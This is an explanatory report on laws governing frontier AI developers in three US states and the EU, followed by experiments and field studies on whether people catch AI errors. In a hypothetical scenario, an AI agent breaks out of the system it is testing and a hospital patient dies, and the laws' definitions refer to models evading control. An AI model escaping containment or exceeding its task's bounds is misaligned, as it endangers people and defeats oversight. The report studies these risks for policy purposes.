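A caseworker who gets a bad recommendation from a general-purpose model can refuse it, but only the developer can fix the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the companies that build frontier models, and the EU's AI Act has a chapter on them.

### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and how far outsiders took part.

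A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying over $1 billion of property, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It would not cover an AI agent wrongly stopping a million families' benefits.

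Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This gives officials some view of recursive self-improvement, which can happen before a model has any customers. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's wording and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for operating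 without a statement is $1,000 a day.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. It also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

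Some developers already admit outside assessors voluntarily, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has followed its framework and the law's transparency rules. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although it cannot make payment depend on the result.

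### Europe's general-purpose model rules

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

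A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Developers that follow the safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. They need to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore see more than Californian officials do, even if less reaches the public than in California.

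The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

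The table compares the four sets of rules. The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
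| **Models** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| **Developer publishes** | Safety framework; report on each model | Safety framework; report on each model | Safety framework; report on each model; redacted audit | Summary of training data; safety summaries where needed |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
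| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Outside checks** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Annual audit | Evaluators under the code; Commission can evaluate |
| **Whistleblowers** | Special protection for safety staff | No special protection | Special protection for safety staff | EU whistleblower law |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
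| **Power to stop a release on safety grounds** | None | None | None | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Disclosure is not control

A developer could discover that its model gives expert help with biological weapons, publish that finding and release the model the same day. It would have met its disclosure duties in all three states as long as its own framework allowed the release. If the framework did not allow it, the developer could change the framework, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's legislators did not claim to have solved this problem in SB 53, which declares an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

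Disclosure does help others hold a company to its promises. Once a company has promised in writing to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks the promise or misleads the public about it. An employee who sees either happen has a specific violation to report, and California forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report one. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

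These laws should therefore help against developers that are dishonest or careless about their own rules, but they do little about a developer that openly takes a risk it considers acceptable and everyone else considers reckless. Of the four laws, only the European rules let an official overrule that judgement, and even the Commission could not stop a developer in California from using the model in its own offices.

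The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report serious incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. A company that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything could fail to report a death without facing those fines.

### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in January 2027, and a software company uses it as an agent to look for security flaws. The agent breaks out of the system it is meant to test and gets into the network of a hospital in Brussels. Alarms stop working and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer learns that its model was the cause.

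All three states would treat this as a critical safety incident, because the developer lost control of a model and someone died. The European dates in the table assume that the developer follows the code of practice.

| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | Police or another suitable authority, if people are still in imminent danger | All three states |
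| Wednesday 3 March | AI Office, if the attack did serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure | EU code |
| Thursday 4 March | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | RAISE; SB 315 |
| Thursday 11 March | AI Office, because a patient died | EU code |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public or the patient's family. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California and New York must each publish a summary by 1 January 2028, ten months after the death, and Illinois must do so a year later. All three will combine incidents and leave out names.

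Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report might show criminals how to repeat the attack. But a regulator could announce within days that a named model had contributed to a death, and leave out how. Air accident investigators often publish preliminary findings within about a month, long before they know the full cause.

Suppose that thieves had copied the model that Monday and nobody had yet been hurt. The European code would give the developer five days to report the theft. The state laws count the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. State officials might therefore learn of the theft only after the best time to act had passed.

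### Who pays for the harm

Fines go to the government, so the patient's family would receive none of the money. New York's law doesn't give victims a right to sue over violations, but they can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

In Europe, the family's position is about to improve. The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and EU countries must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that anyone was careless.

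That could still be hard to prove about a model that even its developer does not fully understand. A court can therefore order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. If both the model and the agent built on it were defective, the family could claim the full amount from either the developer or the software company.

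The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. However, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. If a model escaped from a developer's laboratory before its release, the developer could argue that it had never put the product on the market.

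The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured because an AI misread a brain scan could use it. A mother whose benefit an AI agent had wrongly stopped would instead have to rely on national law, which often means proving that someone was at fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against careless deployers still depend largely on the national laws of the 27 member states.

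### Washington's attempts to override the states

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal statute comparable to the three state laws. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws without such a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws.

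EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. It seems right about the executive order, since a president cannot repeal a state's statute by decree. An agency's rules can override state law, but only where Congress has given the agency that power.

Pressure can change a state's law without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its AI law in May while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, but the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Illinois, by contrast, passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

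Congress could override the states by passing a statute. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says that developers who broke the proposed federal rules could have faced fines and court injunctions.

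Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would require audits and incident reports nationwide, and bar states from placing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reporting or risk transparency. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, another Democrat sought to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

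Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, with Democrats in control of the House. Trahan now wants a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules, whereas a ceiling would prevent them from going further than Congress. Someone would still have to decide what counts as stricter. A state that required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than a federal law on reporting but weaker on audits.

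### Do these rules slow useful work?

Supporters of a single federal law say they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules that slows American companies down. Skadden also calls the state laws a patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three frontier laws "substantially harmonized". The laws' texts support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. They define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet California's deadline too. The complaint would be fairer if thirty states wrote different laws. California applies the same argument to its own cities in SB 53, which overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

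These laws also cause little delay, because a developer can publish its report when it releases the model. The objection is much stronger against a regulator that could hold a model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would save 1,000 lives a month through better diagnoses, but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that killed 500,000 people. During a three-month review, 3,000 people would die whom the model would have saved. The disaster's expected toll is 5,000 deaths, so the review would be worth the delay only if it had more than a 60% chance of catching the danger.

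A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by reviewing a model while its developer was still testing it, or by letting hospitals use it early under supervision. The benefit of a review also depends on its quality, because a regulator that lacked the staff to find the danger would still delay the model but prevent almost no harm.

### Proposals between governments

Three international proposals appeared in November 2026, and none is legally binding. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would be based on the four guardrails he announced, which include openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office says that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

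The G20 cannot make law, so each country would have to write the compact into its own statutes. Britain has not yet passed a statute for frontier developers. A cybersecurity bill that the government plans to pass would require essential services, including health, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the hospital in Brussels had been in Birmingham, that bill would have required it to report the attack, but no British AI law would have placed an equivalent duty on the developer.

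France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is further along, because six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed it. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

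UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them to, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. But the UN gives a vote to countries such as Kenya, which has no seat of its own in the G20 even though an American model could harm its hospitals.

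## Controlled experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Researchers can test whether people catch an AI's errors by planting wrong advice and counting how often people reject it. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, so that any difference in results probably comes from the AI.

### Radiologists and caseworkers given wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. The researchers then planted wrong suggestions among the remaining 40.

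Experience helped radiologists a good deal when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a scan, but even the experts then chose the wrong category more often than the right one. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for almost 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and for under 20% when it was wrong. The experts, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, fell from 82% to 45.5%. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that moderately experienced readers got only 24.8% right when the suggestion was wrong.

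This experiment is strong evidence of automation bias. But because the radiologists always saw a suggestion, it can't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw an answer suggested by a language model chatbot beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so that they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

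On questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong chatbot suggestion, accuracy was 38% for caseworkers working alone, 73% for those who saw a correct suggestion, and 18.5% for those who saw a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers would therefore have answered correctly if they had not seen the wrong suggestion.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate averaged only 76%, although they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. Because they lacked a way to tell which suggestions were wrong, telling them to trust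 the AI less would have made them reject more correct suggestions, and telling them to trust it more would have led them into more errors.

The questions were harder than those caseworkers normally face, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Caseworkers who have the rulebook and time to check it should do better.

### When a person makes an accurate AI worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

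People with an AI did much better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). More importantly, the second result depended on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants:

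| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can recognise a warbler notices when the AI has called it a sparrow, while people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI.

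This supports the competence objection to human authority, which holds that people should stand aside where an AI decides better, and gives a reason to expect reviewers to become less useful as models improve. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and most tested AI systems from before the spread of capable chatbots. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand, which is too few to show whether that works better. The review is therefore mainly evidence against one arrangement, used by many organisations, in which a person looks at the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it.

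### Overseeing discriminatory advice

An AI's error is even harder to catch when it is a slight bias that shows up only across many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

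A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals who used the generic AI relied on it no less than others relied on the fair AI. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when professionals used the fair AI and reversed in favour of men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove professionals' existing nationality bias.

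Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a much higher grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Still, the professionals followed the AI's advice often enough that it biased their choices against women.

These professionals often disagreed with the AI, but that shows only that they were using their own judgement, not that oversight was working well. To find discrimination, a manager would have to compare how often men and women got the job. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends continuous monitoring of results, along with clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

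The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalize from, but if they are typical of their profession, an employer that wants its staff to resist a discriminatory AI will have to tell them so.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Laboratory participants know that nobody will go to jail because of their answers, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial in a working court. After an arrest, the court decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers gave the court a risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases. A formula calculated the score from the person's age and criminal history, and recommended cash bail or release.

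It is hard to tell how often a court gets bail wrong, because nobody learns what a person held on bail would have done if released. Random assignment helps because both halves of the cases should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime if released without bail. If fewer released people commit crimes in one half, the court must have set bail for more of the people who would have committed one. Researchers can therefore compare error rates between the two halves without knowing either rate exactly.

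Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to 1,891 cases. The court disagreed with the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when it did not see the score and in about 24% when it did. Seeing the score therefore changed some decisions but did not make the court more accurate. Always following the score would have imposed needless bail on more people than the court did, and so would always following Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers tested on the same information.

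*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, found no effect on crime, missed court dates, time in jail or racial fairness. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. The report gives two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

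These reasons limit what the trial can show about oversight. Even a court that reviews a weak score well can't gain much from it. The comparison with Llama 3 is also dated, since far stronger models have replaced it, though no model can learn much about a person from a short list of past offences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a wider review of research on AI and judges, similarly concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

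### How many errors a reviewer removes

A reviewer does more harm than good when she introduces more errors than she corrects. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors leaves 10. If she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds 9.8 errors, bringing the total to 19.8, almost as many as without review.

If a better AI makes only 5 errors, the same reviewer catches 2.5 of them and adds almost 10 of her own, leaving about 12.5. She is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly change.

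In general, let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). For this reviewer, the two are equal when the AI gets just under 2% of its decisions wrong.

The caseworkers in Los Angeles were much less accurate than this invented reviewer. On questions that sometimes came with wrong suggestions, they answered correctly 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and incorrectly 27% of the time when it was correct. At those rates, their review would increase an AI's errors from 20 in 1,000 to about 280. Reviewers of ordinary cases should do better, but an agency ought to measure both *f* and *c* before relying on its reviewers.

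An agency can also change which cases people review. Suppose the 100 decisions to which the AI assigns the lowest confidence contain three-quarters of its errors. The reviewer could check only those. Alternatively, she could check every decision, but the agency would change one only if an equally skilled colleague, judging independently, agreed with her.

| Arrangement | Errors left if the AI makes 20 | Errors left if the AI makes 5 |
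|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 5 |
| One person reviews all 1,000 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| One person reviews the 100 least certain | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| One person reviews all 1,000, and a colleague must agree to each change | 15.1 | 3.8 |

The last two arrangements both beat reviewing everything alone, and checking 100 cases takes a tenth of the time. If the reviewer spent some of the time saved reading each file properly, she would probably catch more than half the errors. The colleague would have to read only about 20 files. But if the colleague received only files that the first reviewer wanted to change, she might start to agree out of habit, so the agency should mix in some that the first reviewer had approved.

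The table counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If it is ten times worse to stop a family's benefit by mistake than to pay it by mistake, the agency should have people check the decisions to stop payments and leave most of the others alone. And if the AI reports high confidence in wrong decisions about some kinds of case, reviewers who check only its low-confidence decisions will miss those errors, so the agency would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

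### Sweden divides the work

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an arrangement of this kind. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

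Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due, or within two years.

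| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically clearer, but it may overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*), while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Radiologists might have found some of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The organization's panel thinks most of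 the benefit is real, because the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive.

Even on a cautious reading, the AI arrangement was about as safe as using two radiologists and took much less of radiologists' time. The trial is the best evidence in this section that people and AI can work well together. But it compared two complete systems and had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

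The scores also miss some of the most important cases, interval cancers. Only about 45% of these had received the highest score in the Norwegian data examined in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Sweden's rule would have sent the other 55% or so to a single reader. A newer version of the AI raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but it did no better on interval cancers. A hospital therefore can't assume that an update will improve the scoring of interval cancers.

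### Attempts to help reviewers do better

Developers often add an explanation or a confidence score to an AI's advice to help people notice its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. An explanation may help someone who can already recognize a good reason, but it can also make a wrong answer sound more convincing.

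Dratsch has suggested showing probabilities, teaching radiologists how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published his experiment. The experiment didn't test any of these. Gosciak and colleagues think exact quotations from the rules might help caseworkers check an answer, and are studying whether they do. Quotations seem more promising than a general warning because they give caseworkers something to check.

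Slowing people down has helped them catch some AI errors. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves before they saw it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who only got an explanation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

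Having people and AI judge cases separately can go further than delay. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a scan went to a group discussion if either the radiologists or the AI found it suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading, although the study did not assign women at random. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. This is consistent with the results on reviewers, who may repeat an AI's mistake because, unlike people who answer first, they have already seen its answer.

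An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in the files they check. If it plants 100 errors and its caseworkers catch 50, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If it plants only ten and they catch five, the rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The test is likely to overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, because people who come across an error every few files will look harder than people who come across one a month. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes that nobody should rely on oversight where tests show it does not prevent harm. The agency would then have to find a better safeguard or stop using the AI for those decisions.

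### Questions that need more than a trial

Trials of ordinary size are unlikely to detect rare catastrophic errors. Suppose an AI makes one such error per million decisions. A trial with 100,000 decisions, about the size of Sweden's, would have a 90% chance of seeing none. A government that then used the AI for ten million decisions a year should expect ten of these errors annually.

In these experiments, also, no one was trying to get errors past the reviewer. A fraudster who knew that an agency reviewed only the decisions its AI was unsure about would look for false claims that the AI accepted with confidence. If all 20 errors in the earlier example were of that kind, a reviewer checking the 100 least certain cases would catch none. Testing for this requires people whose job is to try to defeat the system, and they have to keep trying as the system changes.

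The rate at which people catch AI errors also can't determine who should answer for a decision. If a trial showed that caseworkers added nothing to a benefit system's accuracy, the agency might reasonably remove them from the process, but somebody would still have to answer to the families whose benefits it stopped.

Some of the choices depend on value judgements. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% versus 85% in the researchers' own checks). The experiment can't determine how much accuracy an employer should give up to treat women equally. In Wisconsin, the researchers could say that the court's own decisions were clearly better than the score's if needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. Below that figure, the evidence favoured neither.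 Statisticians can calculate the figure, but a legislature should decide how bad needless cash bail is compared with a crime.

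## Field studies of people working alongside AI

Field studies follow people who use AI or simpler algorithms in their jobs, where decisions have consequences and people work under time pressure. They are usually harder to interpret than experiments, because researchers can't plant errors in real court cases and often don't know what the right decision would have been.

### Judges who disagree with the score

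Since 2002, Virginia has given its judges a score that estimates how likely people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes are to offend again. The state hoped to keep low-risk people out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

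Judges' treatment of young defendants is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may be misjudging the risk, or may understand it and think something else matters more. Counting every departure from the score as an error ignores the second possibility.

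Kentucky's bail courts show how discretion can also produce unfairness. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. The economist Alex Albright found that the gap in courts' treatment of Black and white defendants widened after the law. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises two reasons: judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

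The second reason can create a gap even if every judge treats everyone in the courtroom alike. Suppose judges in one county follow lenient recommendations 80% of the time, and 900 white and 100 Black defendants receive such recommendations. In another county, judges follow them 60% of the time, and 500 defendants of each race receive them. About 73% of the white defendants get the lenient outcome, but only 63% of the Black defendants do. No appeal against a single decision would reveal this, so someone has to compare the counties.

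In a later study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases, independent of any information in the score. Albright's explanation is that judges can point to the official recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. A tool meant to inform judges may therefore also make them feel less accountable for the result.

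### Why child welfare workers resisted faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally ran something close to an experiment. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of earlier reports, criminal cases, benefits and health care. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

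The county later discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Their decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

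The workers had two advantages over the Los Angeles caseworkers who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* also identifies this access to records as important. If the glitch had left three earlier reports out of the calculation, a worker could still find them in the file and see that the score was too low. The county also expected workers to treat the score as one consideration among several, so disagreeing with it was part of their job.

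This is encouraging evidence about errors that a worker can check. It is weaker evidence about a model that reads the file correctly but gives too much weight to, for instance, a parent's old criminal conviction, since nothing in the file would contradict the score. Most of the glitch's errors were also small. Even a corrected score is only a prediction, so the study can't show that the workers made the right decision about each child.

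Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same county and reported in 2022 that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparities. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
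|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

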